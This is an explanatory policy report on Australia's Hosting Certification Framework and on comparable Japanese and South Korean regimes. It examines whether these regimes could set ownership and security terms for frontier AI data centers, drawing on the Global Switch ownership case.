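# Cloud and data-center certification and pre-screening in Australia, Japan and South Korea, and their possible use for frontier AI compute

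## What do these regimes regulate, and what is frontier AI compute?

Australia, Japan and South Korea each run a scheme under which the government examines certain computer systems, or the companies behind them, before they are used for important work. Australia's Hosting Certification Framework (HCF), released in March 2021, covers companies that host federal government data. They can hold one of two certificates, Certified Strategic or the lower-level Certified Assured. South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) certifies cloud services that public bodies buy, though the country's National Intelligence Service is due to replace it with its own single security check. In Japan, Chapter III of the Economic Security Promotion Act (ESPA) of 2022 requires designated operators (companies the government has named as providers of essential services) to notify the government before they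 install equipment or software on which those services depend. All three schemes have been under revision in 2025 and 2026.

The officials who drew up these rules wanted to protect government records and keep electricity, banking and other essential services running. They were hardly thinking of frontier AI compute, meaning the large clusters of AI chips on which companies train or run the most capable AI models. Developers now plan such clusters in all three countries, many of them for American tenants. Could a host, the country where a data center stands, use these rules to set terms for frontier AI compute, such as who may own the site or how well the operator must guard the models inside it?

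Certification and pre-screening differ in which companies they bind. Certification is a government's finding that a provider meets set requirements, and public bodies usually need to see it before they may buy. A company that never applies loses those customers but can still sell to others. Pre-screening is a government review of a planned installation or contract before it goes ahead, with power to recommend or order changes. A company with a duty to notify the government must do so even if it stops selling to the state.

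Data-center owners can still have a strong commercial reason to get certified. Government agencies, and the cloud companies that resell hosting to them, are often the anchor tenants of large Australian data centers, according to Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary. Their rent supports the building's financing, and their tenancies depend on the building keeping its HCF certificate, so the owner has good reason to accept the government's conditions. The owner has much less reason to accept them if the main tenant is an AI developer with no government data on the premises.

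### The layers of a data center

Running an AI model in a data center usually involves several companies. On 8 September 2026 the Australian company Firmus announced that it would supply OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, with computing capacity from two data centers in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity* (2026). The lowest layer in this arrangement is the land and the building, with its power supply and cooling. The second layer is the cloud provider, Firmus, which sells the use of computers. The third is the AI developer, OpenAI, which buys that capacity and runs its models on it. The top layer is the end user, which might be an insurance company in Osaka that uses ChatGPT. If Firmus rents the buildings from a Malaysian landlord (Firmus did not name the owner in its announcement), these four companies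 come from four countries, and only the landlord is from the country where the data centers are located.

The layers can also merge or split. At the Western Downs Digital Park, a campus proposed for farmland in Queensland, there is no separate cloud provider. The Singapore-based developer Zerra DC would build the campus and the American AI company Anthropic would be the anchor tenant, according to techAU's *Zerra DC announces 2.16 GW datacenter for Anthropic in Australia* (2026). Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026) reports that the lease documents for the first stage are in the name of an Australian subsidiary of Anthropic, so the tenant is an American-owned Australian company. At Chiba, near Tokyo, the lowest layer is split among several companies. The Japanese power company JERA would provide land and electricity, the British firm RHAELM would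 lead the development, and the American manufacturer Dell would supply the computers, with the American investment firm Apollo as intended financier, according to Exame's *O plano de US$ 140 bilhões do Japão para data centers* (2026).

In colocation, one company owns the building and power supply and another installs its own computers there. A hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run cloud services at global scale, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Hyperscalers build their own data centers and also rent space in other companies' buildings, so a single hyperscaler may be landlord, tenant and cloud provider in different places. On top of colocation, some firms now sell "GPU-as-a-service", in which customers reserve AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) without owning them.

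Engineers divide a cloud service into two parts. The data plane stores and processes customers' data, such as when a tax official opens a file. The control plane creates and deletes machines, manages accounts and permissions, and sets up networks. An administrator uses it to give a colleague access to that file. The two parts can be in different countries. A provider could keep every Australian file on disks in Canberra while its engineers in Seattle could still change who may open them, so a rule about where data must stay does not fully settle who controls the service. At a site that one AI developer rents whole, the developer or its cloud provider would normally run the control plane. The landlord, which is probably the easiest company for a host country to reach, controls physical access and the power supply.

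### What sets a frontier site apart

The most visible difference from an ordinary government cloud is size, which the industry measures in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW) of electrical power. The figures need some care because developers quote both the power available to the computers and the site's total draw, including cooling. Western Downs would have 1.44 GW for its computers and draw about 2.16 GW from the grid at its peak. NextDC, Australia's largest listed data center company, had activated 120 MW in total by early 2026, according to a figure from the bank UBS reported in *Market Concerns Eclipse NextDC's Growth Outlook* (Ecuyer, 2026). Each of the four buildings at Western Downs would have three times that capacity.

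American sites are larger still. A campus in Ohio starts at 4.25 GW, with OpenAI as tenant and the developer SB Energy supplying the land, power and building shells, according to Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*. All the data centers in Japan together consume about 1.7 GW, according to an International Data Center Authority estimate in TechRadar's *‘The keyword is speed to power’*. Planned capacity and actual consumption are different measures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The Korean internet company Naver expects a 200 MW site at Sejong to hold about 100,000 GPUs, as Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW* reports. At the same ratio, Western Downs would hold roughly 700,000.

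A frontier site also tends to have one main tenant, whereas a government cloud serves many agencies, and often private customers, from shared equipment. Rules for government clouds therefore give much attention to keeping customers apart. Physical separation uses separate hardware, while logical separation uses software such as access control, encryption and virtualization (which makes one machine behave as several). A campus leased to a single AI developer has physical separation more or less by default. This is weak evidence that it is secure, because separating tenants does not stop the more likely threats there, which are a dishonest employee, a compromised supplier or an intruder who comes in over the network.

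Government clouds and frontier AI sites also hold different assets. A government cloud holds records, and their theft harms the host country's own citizens and agencies. A frontier site holds model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips without paying to train it, and can try to remove any restraints the developer built in. The theft first harms the developer, a foreign company. If the model is capable of serious harm, for instance in cyberattacks, later victims could be anywhere. This makes the host's interest in preventing theft harder to fit into a law about its own data.

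Training creates or updates a model, and inference runs it to answer prompts. Inference sites matter to a host that worries about dangerous models, because chips cannot run a model without its weights in memory. Western Downs, which is for inference alone according to techAU, would therefore need a copy of the weights. Training sites also hold models that the developer has not yet released, and perhaps not yet tested. Both kinds of site count as frontier AI compute if the models are among the most capable.

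### The projects in the three countries

Western Downs, at A$32 billion, is the largest of the Australian plans. In Sydney, NextDC is to build and operate an A$7 billion site at Eastern Creek, with OpenAI as anchor tenant. In Japan, the Chiba partners plan up to 400 MW for more than US$15 billion. The Sydney-based operator AirTrunk said on 4 December 2026 that it would add roughly 900 MW in Osaka, greater Tokyo and elsewhere for about US$19 billion, according to The Business Times' *AirTrunk plans about US$20 billion for Japan data centre buildout*. The Japanese company NTT Data was also close to a deal in October for a US$6.3 billion site in Osaka for Anthropic, if a newspaper report repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Days After Trump’s “Tremendous Tax” Threat* (2026) is right. In South Korea, SK Hyper, the data center arm of SK Telecom, is developing 900 MW at Ulsan beside a 100 MW project for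 AWS. It wants foreign technology companies to use the country for both training and inference, its chief executive told Bloomberg in an interview carried by The Business Times' *SK Group’s data centre arm in talks to fund US$350 billion AI* (2026). Naver's 200 MW project at Sejong has two foreign partners, the investor Brookfield and the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI plans two much smaller sites with Samsung and SK, in South Jeolla and Pohang, with an initial capacity of 20 MW, according to 공's *오픈AI, 삼성전자·SK하이닉스와 협력 가속화…한국 데이터센터 3월 착공*.

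Much of this capacity is still only planned. The Chiba partners have signed a memorandum of understanding. *글로벌 사업자와 조건 협의 중...SKT, 울산 AIDC 2029년 가동 목표* (정, 2026) reports that in November SK Telecom had a building permit for part of the Ulsan capacity, was still negotiating terms with three or four global operators, and aimed to open the site in stages from 2029. CNA's *NextDC pauses uncontracted projects after Australian data centre woes* (2026) reports that NextDC said in the same month that it would stop work on every project without a customer contract, after power delays and local opposition held up its Melbourne expansion. Its chief executive did not say how many projects would be affected. The policy of the tenants' home government is also uncertain. Freedom Bunker reports that President Trump threatened on 20 November to put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data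 centers abroad.

The Japanese and South Korean governments nevertheless expect much more. Japan's expects AI data centers to demand over 10 GW within five years, according to The Business Times' *Japan to steer data centres to power-rich sites to meet rising demand*, and South Korea's has set a target of 18.4 GW by 2035, according to Telecompaper's *South Korea targets over 18GW of data centre capacity under AI mega-project*. These figures are ambitions rather than forecasts, but they show that countries are competing to host the data centers on which they might want to impose conditions. That competition will probably limit how strict any one country is willing to be.

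On 27 November the Queensland government held up a frontier AI project by barring the regional council from deciding on the Western Downs project for 60 business days. Exame reports that the order cites electricity, water and the effects on local infrastructure and the community. It does not list the safety of the models Anthropic would run there among the grounds. A planning power of this kind can stop a building, but it is far less clear whether it could also govern what happens inside one.

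### Four questions for every regime

These powers differ widely, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each. The first is whether the rule binds the landlord, the cloud provider, the AI developer, or only the customer who buys from them. The second is what triggers a review, which could be an application for a certificate, the purchase of new equipment or a change of owner. Officials may never review a site where no such event occurs. The third is what the state may demand, from paperwork to ownership and control conditions, which limit who may own, direct or operate a provider. The fourth is what happens if the company refuses, or agrees and then doesn't comply. Losing a certificate would have little effect on an AI developer that didn't need one.

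Australia also reviews foreign investment, separately from the HCF. At Western Downs, for example, the review covers Anthropic's lease because Anthropic is a foreign tenant. The lease still needed approval in September 2026 and cannot go ahead without it. According to Mondaq, the Treasury usually attaches a standard set of conditions, mostly restrictions on access to data, which investors negotiate case by case.

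## What does Australia's Hosting Certification Framework require of owners and operators?

Under the HCF, the Australian government sets terms as a customer. A company that wants to host sensitive federal data has to open its ownership, staff and suppliers to inspection, and agree in advance to certain consequences if it later comes under new ownership. Foreign-investment review, by contrast, lets the government attach conditions to a particular purchase or lease.

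### From the 2019 strategy to the 2021 framework

The government released its Whole-of-Government Hosting Strategy in March 2019, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Framework overview*. By then Chinese investors had bought into the parent company of Global Switch, whose Sydney data center held Defence files. The strategy set out principles for companies that hold government data. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which then ran this part of federal IT policy, added the procedure, the Hosting Certification Framework, on 10 March 2021. The law firm Holding Redlich (2021) linked the framework to official concern about data sovereignty and, more generally, cyber incidents and national security.

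The Digital Transformation Agency began certification with data center companies that were already on a government purchasing panel, according to its *Release of the Hosting Certification Framework* (2021). Cloud companies and managed-service companies, which run their customers' IT systems, could register their interest but had to wait for a second phase at the end of 2021.

The Digital Transformation Agency also renamed the higher level, from "Certified Sovereign Data Centre" in the strategy to "Certified Strategic Hosting Provider" in the framework. It attributed the change to industry feedback, which it did not describe, and said the scope and threshold of the assessment were the same as before. The new name probably describes the scheme better. "Sovereign" suggests an Australian-owned company, whereas a Strategic provider is one that lets the government specify ownership and control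 conditions, which a foreign-owned company can agree to. The American company AWS was among the first four cloud providers to receive the certificate, according to iTnews' *Govt certifies first four 'strategic' cloud providers*. "Hosting provider" also covers a cloud company that doesn't own a data center.

### Who runs the scheme, and which version applies

The government moved the HCF from the DTA to the Department of Home Affairs on 1 May 2023, according to the department's *Safeguarding Australian Government data*. Home Affairs is now the "Certifying Authority", which assesses applicants and issues certificates.

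The March 2021 framework was still in force in July 2026. Australian Government Architecture's *Hosting certification framework*, an entry in the government's online catalogue of digital policies, dates the last update to March 2021.

Home Affairs has been working on a replacement, Hosting Certification Framework 2. It opened a consultation in July 2025, stopped registering new applicants that November, and in April 2026 asked certified companies to comment on a revised contract. The Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026) announced a new edition of the government's general security policy, issued on 1 July 2026, that "enables future reforms" to the framework. The reform was therefore still incomplete at that date.

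### Policy for agencies, a contract for providers

The HCF is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. Agencies must follow it because of the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the government's rulebook for protecting its people, information and resources. The government made the HCF mandatory by amending the PSPF's policy on IT systems, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Policy amendment*. The PSPF binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Bodies with their own legal personality, such as government-owned companies, can treat it as good practice. An agency that stores PROTECTED files with an uncertified company therefore breaches government policy, but the company does not breach the HCF by taking the work, because it never agreed to follow the framework.

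Certified companies take on their duties under the HCF by signing a Deed of Certification. Home Affairs describes the deed as the basis of their obligations, according to Gliddon (2026), in *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms*. A deed is a formal signed promise, which the government can enforce in court even if it gave the company nothing in return. A company that has not signed one has no obligations to the government under the HCF.

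The framework has one direct link to statute, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires the operators of important data storage assets to maintain a risk management program. Home Affairs treats a Strategic certificate as proof that the holder has met this duty, so Strategic providers are exempt. This makes the certificate somewhat more valuable to a company that would otherwise have to run the program.

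### Which data and which companies

According to Department of Home Affairs guidance, agencies must use certified services for sensitive government data, for whole-of-government systems (those serving the government as a whole rather than one agency) and for systems rated PROTECTED. PROTECTED is the lowest of Australia's three security classifications, below SECRET and TOP SECRET. Skyhigh Security (2026), a vendor whose products have passed an assessment at this level, paraphrases the definition as information whose compromise could significantly damage national interests, organizations or individuals.

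The Department of Home Affairs is not entirely consistent about whether agencies must use certified providers. Its *Government Customers* page says that from 30 June 2022 all new hosting contracts, and all extensions of old ones, must be with certified providers. Elsewhere the same page says "should" instead of "must", and it allows agencies to use an uncertified provider for non-sensitive data or where their own risk assessment permits it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads this exception narrowly. Its publication *Hosting Certification Framework* advises that uncertified providers may not host PROTECTED or whole-of-government systems, which would leave agencies discretion only over less important data.

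Only data center providers and cloud providers that sell hosting directly to government customers can apply for certification. The scheme also affects their suppliers, because a cloud provider must show that it uses only data centers that are certified or have passed a full assessment. For example, if a cloud company rents a hall in Melbourne and sells storage to the tax office, Home Affairs must examine the building before the company can use it for certified services, even if the landlord has no contract with any agency.

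The current scheme does not cover companies that sell software as a service (SaaS) or manage other firms' IT. Home Affairs has considered including them in the second version under a reduced set of rules, according to InnovationAus' *Home Affairs mulls cut-down data sovereignty rules for SaaS*.

### How a company gets certified

The Department of Home Affairs sets out a six-step certification procedure on its *Service Providers* page. A company first reads a guide to the requirements and then registers its interest. It may then bid for government tenders at the level it has registered for, even before it is certified. If an agency prefers an uncertified bidder, it should make the contract conditional on certification.

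Home Affairs then issues an assessment pack, a set of forms on the company and its services. A data center company must show that either the whole facility or a separate enclave was built to the PSPF's specifications for secure zones. An enclave is an area for government work with its own clear perimeter. One floor of a large commercial building can therefore be certified without the rest of the building.

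The formal assessment comes next and takes three to six months on average. Officials collect documents, inspect sites and hold workshops with the applicant. They require an accredited assessor's report on physical security, and they accept reports from a separate government cybersecurity assessment program as evidence. The process is likely to take longer for a company with many subcontractors.

A successful applicant receives a certificate with an identification number for each service that Home Affairs has assessed. Agencies ask for this number when they buy a service, and can check it with Home Affairs. The certificate covers only the assessed services, so a company may also sell services that no official has examined. The sixth step, keeping the certificate, continues for as long as the company holds it.

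New companies have been unable to start this process since 3 November 2025, when Home Affairs paused registrations until the reform is complete. The pause also covers supplementary assessments, so it may delay certified providers that planned to add a new service or building, although Home Affairs says that certified providers will not be affected.

### What the assessors examine

The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework (HCF) Application and Readiness Guide* sets out 16 categories of requirements. Home Affairs warns that the guide is not the official assessment matrix, so it shows applicants what assessors will look at but not how they will score it.

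On ownership, the company must show that "low-risk entities" own the majority of it. The guide doesn't define low risk or ban foreign owners. The company must also describe its corporate structure and explain how those in control will make decisions consistent with the Commonwealth's interests. A second category applies the same test to the people who set the company's strategy and direction, and a company can meet one test without meeting the other. For example, if a foreign fund held 30% of the shares, the majority would be in other hands, but if the fund also had the right to choose the chief executive, assessors would have reason to examine it closely.

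The requirement for land and buildings is milder. The company must "communicate any risks" that come from whoever owns or controls the site and its core infrastructure. Many data center operators lease their land, and a strict rule against foreign landlords would probably have excluded some of them.

The rules on staff are more exact. Anyone in a key or otherwise relevant role who can enter secured areas without an escort needs at least a Negative Vetting Level 1 clearance, which allows access to material up to SECRET. Ancillary staff with unescorted access to the facility need at least the lower Baseline clearance, and escorts need clearances too. The government's vetting agency normally clears only Australian citizens, so a foreign operator has to hire cleared staff in Australia or pay cleared escorts to accompany engineers it brings in from abroad.

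Home Affairs also wants assurance that foreign companies in the supply chain, which includes the suppliers of water, gas and back-up power, pose no risk to the Commonwealth. Low-risk entities must own and control the firms that provide guards, cleaners and technical maintenance, and these workers should spend as little time on site as the job allows. The company must also assess the owners of the systems that monitor the facility.

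The guide does not separately require data to stay in a particular country. It restricts location indirectly, by allowing cloud providers to host certified services only in facilities or zones that meet the framework's requirements. A separate category covers remote access by support workers "within and outside of Australia". The provider must show how it manages their access and control, so the HCF evidently does not prohibit foreign support staff altogether. This category comes closest to covering the control plane, and the public text requires the provider to manage remote access but not to keep it in Australia. Another category requires protection for data in storage, in transit and during processing.

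### Duties after certification

An HCF certificate does not expire, but the provider must keep meeting the minimum requirements, complete a review every year and report on its government contracts twice a year. The Department of Home Affairs has standard forms for these on its *Resources and policies* page.

The most important duty for owners is the provider's duty to tell Home Affairs about any "Relevant Change", meaning a potential or upcoming change that may adversely affect the Commonwealth. The guide mentions changes to ownership, the facility, services and personnel. Since the duty covers potential changes, a company should report a sale while it is still under negotiation. Home Affairs depends on the company for this information, and a seller who wants a quick deal may be tempted to decide that the change is harmless and not report it.

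Part of the reform is meant to deal with that weakness. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) proposed periodic audits, better incident reporting and a "graduated enforcement framework" for companies that break the rules, with incentives for those that comply well. It also proposed revising the Deed of Certification as the scheme's main legal instrument and moving all existing providers onto the new terms. The word "graduated" suggests that Home Affairs wants penalties short of revoking a certificate. These would be useful because revoking a large data center's certificate would also cause trouble for every agency hosted there.

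### Strategic and Assured compared

The Strategic level is distinctive because the provider lets the government specify ownership and control conditions. These can cover who may hold shares in the company or direct it, and on what terms, for as long as the company wants to remain Strategic. The public documents don't list the conditions, but hypothetical examples include a cap on a foreign shareholder's stake or a requirement that certain directors hold security clearances.

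At the Assured level, a provider faces a financial penalty if it makes a significant change to its ownership, control or operations that may increase the risk to its government customers. According to the Department of Home Affairs, the penalties aim to minimize the "transition costs" that the change imposes on the Commonwealth, which are the costs of moving systems and data to another provider. In its 2021 announcement, the Digital Transformation Agency referred to financial "penalties or incentives", so a deed might also reward a provider for avoiding such changes.

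Strategic providers accept the government's conditions and also face financial penalties if they breach their certification. Home Affairs describes the penalties at the Assured level as lower than those at the Strategic level.

| | Certified Strategic | Certified Assured |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control conditions | The provider lets the government specify them | Not a feature of this level |
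| Financial penalties for transition costs | Higher | Lower |
| Reports to Home Affairs | More | Fewer |
| Security controls | Increased | Fewer additional protections |
| Intended customers | Agencies with a high-risk profile, or that want extra protection | Agencies with a low-risk profile whose data needs no extra protection |
| May host PROTECTED systems | Yes | Yes |

Each agency chooses the level of hosting after assessing its own risks and the sensitivity of its data, so PROTECTED data does not automatically require a Strategic provider. However, Home Affairs expects most agencies to seek Strategic hosting.

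### A certified company is sold

The difference between the levels is easiest to see in a sale. A hypothetical company, Murray Data, owns a certified data center in Canberra. An Australian pension fund holds 70% of the company and the founders hold 30%. A federal department keeps PROTECTED files in the building, and a certified cloud company rents one hall and sells storage to three other agencies. A foreign infrastructure fund offers A$1 billion for the pension fund's stake.

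Murray Data has to report the possible sale to Home Affairs. The buyer may separately have to notify the Treasurer, because foreign-investment law generally covers stakes of 10% or more in a "national security business", according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment In Australian Data Centres* (2026). Home Affairs then has to decide whether low-risk entities would still own the majority of Murray Data. The buyer would hold 70%, so this depends on whether officials consider the buyer low-risk. If they do, and they find its plans acceptable, the certificate can probably continue with little change.

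If officials have doubts about the sale and Murray Data is Certified Strategic, the government can set conditions. It could require that the fund buy no more than 40%, or that the fund's representatives take no part in decisions about the government halls. The fund may accept, since the government tenancies are part of what it is paying for. If it refuses and buys the 70% anyway, Murray Data breaches the terms of its certificate and has to pay the higher penalty. The HCF does not appear to give Home Affairs the power to stop the sale. Only the Treasurer could do that, under investment law.

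If Murray Data is Certified Assured, the HCF gives the government no right to specify who owns the company, but the government can claim a financial penalty if the sale increases the risk to its agencies. If the department would need A$12 million to move its files and the deed sets the penalty at A$10 million, the department recovers most of its costs and taxpayers bear the other A$2 million. A penalty based on moving costs therefore compensates the government reasonably well, but it is unlikely to deter a large sale because it is small relative to the price, only 1% in this example.

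The cloud company in the rented hall can host its certified services only in facilities that meet the framework's requirements at the appropriate level. If the building loses its certificate at either level, the company has to move or find another way to satisfy Home Affairs. Its three agencies may then face disruption because of a sale that neither they nor the company took part in. A large tenant therefore has good reason to ask for a lease clause requiring the landlord to stay certified.

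### What is not public, and what applies to AI

Home Affairs does not publish the terms of the deeds that companies have signed, the size of the penalties or the conditions it has imposed on Strategic providers. It offered the 2025 draft of the new policy by email on request. Gliddon reported that the six-week consultation on the revised deed in April 2026 was open only to companies that already held certificates. There are reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published list of conditions could reveal a company's weak points or embarrass its shareholders. But outsiders can't tell how strict the conditions are, or whether the government has ever used the framework's strongest clause, its right to specify conditions against an owner's wishes.

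None of the 16 categories in the readiness guide mentions artificial intelligence, AI chips or model weights. The government's announcement of the 2026 PSPF mentions AI only in relation to training on how to use it.

General rules can still apply to an AI service when an agency is the customer. If a department wanted a chatbot to summarize PROTECTED files, the cloud that processed those files would need a certificate, as it would for email. The chatbot's developer might not need one, because the present scheme does not cover companies that sell only finished software. The assessment would concern the department's data, and would not cover the model's safety or how well the developer protected its weights from theft.

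The HCF could also affect an AI developer that shares a data center with government customers. The data center must keep government and private customers apart, restrict access across the facility and show that nobody on Australia's sanctions list can get in. If the certificate covers the whole building, the developer's technicians might need security clearances, or escorts who have them, to reach their own machines. If it covers only an enclave on another floor, they would probably notice little beyond being unable to enter it.

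## How can foreign-owned companies hold Australia's highest certificate?

AWS received its Strategic certificate late in 2021, alongside three local cloud providers that specialized in government work: Vault Cloud, Sliced Tech and AUCloud. The agency had already certified eight data center sites run by the American company Equinix and two run by Fujitsu of Japan (Moore, 2021, *Three companies added to list of ‘Certified Strategic’ data centre providers*).

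Michael Pezzullo, then head of Home Affairs, said the scheme's tighter rules would "not be very attractive" to multinational cloud companies, according to InnovationAus. But AWS got its certificate within months, and its main American competitors later got theirs.

### Who is on the list

The Department of Home Affairs' *Certified Service Providers* page listed 28 companies in May 2026. Thirteen run data centers and 16 sell cloud services, with Macquarie Technology in both groups. All 28 are at the Strategic level, so in practice the HCF seems to have only one level. Every foreign company on the list has accepted the government's right to set ownership and control conditions.

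Home Affairs does not publish the companies' owners, so the split below is approximate.

| | Data centers | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign parent or main owners | AirTrunk, Digital Realty, Equinix, Fujitsu | AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Listed on the Australian stock exchange, or Australian-owned by its own account | DigiCo, Macquarie Technology, NextDC, Telstra | GoHosting, Macquarie Technology |
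| Mixed or unconfirmed ownership | Australian Data Centres, Canberra Data Centres (CDC), Cloud Carrier, DCI, Springfield (Polaris) | AUCloud, Centorrino, Deloitte, Emantra, Ironstar, Medihost, Secure Collaboration, Sliced Tech, Vault Cloud |

At least nine of the 28 therefore have foreign owners. Many of the companies in the bottom row are probably Australian, but published descriptions of ownership can be unreliable. Data Center Dynamics described CDC in 2020 as "100 percent Australian-owned", although the New Zealand investor Infratil had bought nearly half of it in 2016.

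The certificates cover only part of each company's operations. AWS, Google and Microsoft are certified only for their Australian regions, the groups of data centers they run in the country. Equinix has one fully certified building, in Canberra, and ten sites where only an enclave is certified.

### What the framework's text says about foreign owners

The list suggests that the government wants influence over changes and operations but does not insist on Australian ownership. The framework's wording supports this, because it defines sovereignty as the government's ability to specify and maintain "stringent ownership and control conditions", as the law firm Holding Redlich pointed out in 2021. The firm concluded that a company does not have to be Australian-owned or Australian-controlled, even for the Strategic certificate.

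According to InnovationAus, a Strategic provider guarantees the government that it will not change its ownership, operations or strategic direction in a way that harms the Commonwealth's interests, the public's confidence in the Commonwealth, or the certainty of service under current contracts. If the provider breaks the contract and an agency has to leave, the provider pays the full cost of the move. Its support staff may work abroad, but only in "locations that do not pose a threat to the Commonwealth".

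The duty to report a Relevant Change covers many ordinary business changes. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification steps* page lists changes to the board, the management team or subcontractors, sales of Australian land and transfers of leases. If the deed applies to a parent company's board, Amazon would have to consider whether a new director in Seattle might adversely affect the Commonwealth. InnovationAus reported in 2021 that providers needed the government's approval for such changes. Home Affairs' current instructions mention only reporting, a much weaker duty.

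Two Australian providers have described the scheme as stricter than this. NEXTDC tells customers in *Expanding Australia’s Sovereign Digital Foundations* (2025) that the certificate confirms a site is "Australian-controlled, Australian-operated", which can't be true of Equinix's buildings or Google's cloud. When the framework came out, Macquarie claimed that companies relying on remote support could not get either certificate, according to Scoop's *Macquarie Welcomes Hosting Certification Framework*, but the framework allows support from abroad. Both companies compete with foreign ones for government tenants and gain if customers see the certificate as a mark of Australian control.

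Still, ownership matters a lot, because officials decide which majority owners are low-risk. They have evidently accepted American and Japanese parent companies. In 2021 Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, referring to one operator in particular, described the scheme as "designed to marginalise China-owned data centre operators".

### Global Switch: a landlord changes hands

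Global Switch, a London-based data center company, owned two high-security buildings in the Sydney suburb of Ultimo. Government tenants kept classified information there, including Defence and intelligence files, according to The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017). In December 2016 a Chinese consortium called Elegant Jubilee completed its purchase of 49% of the company for £2.4 billion, or about A$4 billion. Defence was then more than halfway through a ten-year lease.

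The government responded by imposing foreign-investment conditions on how Global Switch ran and secured the site, and Defence decided to leave. The department expected the move to cost up to A$200 million, and went ahead despite the company's assurances that Defence's files were safe. It planned to move the files back to a government-owned data center when the lease ended in September 2020.

The conditions are not public, but Greg Moriarty, the secretary of the Defence department, said in a statement that foreign-investment conditions can restrict the involvement of non-citizens and require security vetting (Moriarty, 2021). He added that officials continuously monitored Global Switch's compliance and that the Treasurer could intervene if the company broke the terms.

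Chinese investors meanwhile increased their stake, though accounts differ on the amounts. The consortium bought another 2% in January 2018, according to *Global Switch*, a newsletter from the campaign group ukctransparency. Data Center Dynamics reported that the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang became the majority shareholder in August 2019, while Information Age called it only the largest single shareholder, after a purchase of 24%. On either account, Chinese investors by then held most of the shares in Defence's landlord.

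### Eight years to leave and come back

Moving out took far longer than planned. The government told its departments to leave by September 2020, but many, including Defence and Home Affairs, missed the deadline, according to InnovationAus' *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b*. The Australian Taxation Office was relatively quick, signing a ten-year, A$73 million deal with CDC in April 2020.

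Home Affairs, the companies regulator, the communications regulator and the Australian Digital Health Agency agreed on a new deadline of June 2022. The first three met it, but the health agency moved its sensitive data a week late and blamed supply-chain problems. Leaving the data centre cost the four agencies A$115 million, according to documents cited in iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* (2022).

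Defence moved its most sensitive data out in May 2020. That October it extended its lease to September 2025 for A$53.5 million, according to iTnews' *Defence delays Global Switch data centre exit by up to five years*. Prime Minister Scott Morrison defended the delayed exit, saying Defence had moved the sensitive material ahead of schedule and under budget. Moriarty argued that the remaining data was safe because Defence kept full operational control of it, with guards on site around the clock and its own network monitoring.

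This argument matters because it implies that a tenant can protect itself from a landlord it doesn't trust. But Defence did not rely on it for its most sensitive files, and the landlord still controls the power, the cooling and the building around the locked room.

Defence finished moving out of Global Switch in June 2024, seven years after deciding to leave. iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry* quotes a spokesperson as saying the data had gone to an "Australian-owned and operated data centre". iTnews understood that Defence's overall hosting was by then split between CDC, Microsoft and AWS.

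The total cost is hard to work out from these figures. The Taxation Office's A$73 million also pays for ten years of hosting, and Defence's A$200 million was an early estimate.

The Australian asset manager HMC Capital then agreed to buy the Sydney business for almost A$1.94 billion, according to techpartner.news' *Global Switch Australia to come back under local ownership in $1.94bn deal*. DigiCo, a property trust that HMC created and listed on the Australian stock exchange, took over the buildings in December 2024, six months after Defence had left. It upgraded the site's security with Thales Australia, the local arm of a French defence company.

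In August 2025 Home Affairs certified the site, now called SYD1, at the Strategic level (GovTech Review, *Sydney data centre granted Certified Strategic status*, 2025). DigiCo's shares rose 7.2% that morning (Capital Brief, *DigiCo data centre receives certified status from govt*), apparently because investors valued access to government tenants. Agencies can now rent space again in buildings that the government had spent years moving them out of. The most obvious change at the site was its new owner, though the upgrades presumably helped it get certified.

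### How far the case shaped the scheme

The timing suggests that officials designed the HCF mainly with Global Switch in mind. The hosting strategy came out in 2019, while agencies were trying to leave Global Switch, and the framework began applying to new contracts in June 2022, at the four agencies' deadline. Home Affairs' overview covers only general risks from ownership and supply chains and does not mention the company.

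The scheme's design also fits the Global Switch case. Global Switch gained a new part-owner in the middle of its tenants' leases, and the public paid for the tenants to move. The HCF's duty to disclose a sale and its financial penalties are aimed at that problem. They might not have kept the Chinese investors out, because even a penalty equal to Defence's full A$200 million estimate for moving would have been only 5% of what the investors paid for their first stake. The foreign-investment conditions bound Global Switch itself, regardless of what its tenants did, and the HCF has not replaced those conditions.

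### Sales since certification, and the enforcement record

AirTrunk is probably the best available example of how the scheme handles a change of owner. It held a Strategic certificate in July 2022, when a group led by Macquarie, the Australian bank, owned it. In 2024 investors led by the American firm Blackstone bought the company for about A$24 billion. Its two Sydney buildings and one in Melbourne were still on the government's list in May 2026. Officials may have considered the buyers low-risk, or they may have attached conditions to the certificate. Only conditions would show that the government had used the powers it reserved, and public information doesn't establish which happened.

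There appears to be no public case in which the government has collected a penalty under the HCF, revoked a certificate or imposed an ownership condition on an unwilling company. This is only limited evidence of inaction, because Home Affairs does not announce unsuccessful applications and applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement along with the deed. A modest penalty or a privately negotiated condition could easily stay secret. Revoking a large provider's certificate would be much harder to hide, since the company's name would disappear from the list and its government tenants would have to move, so the government probably has not done this to any major provider. Home Affairs seems to think enforcement needs work, since its 2025 reform plan called for "clear consequences for non-compliance".

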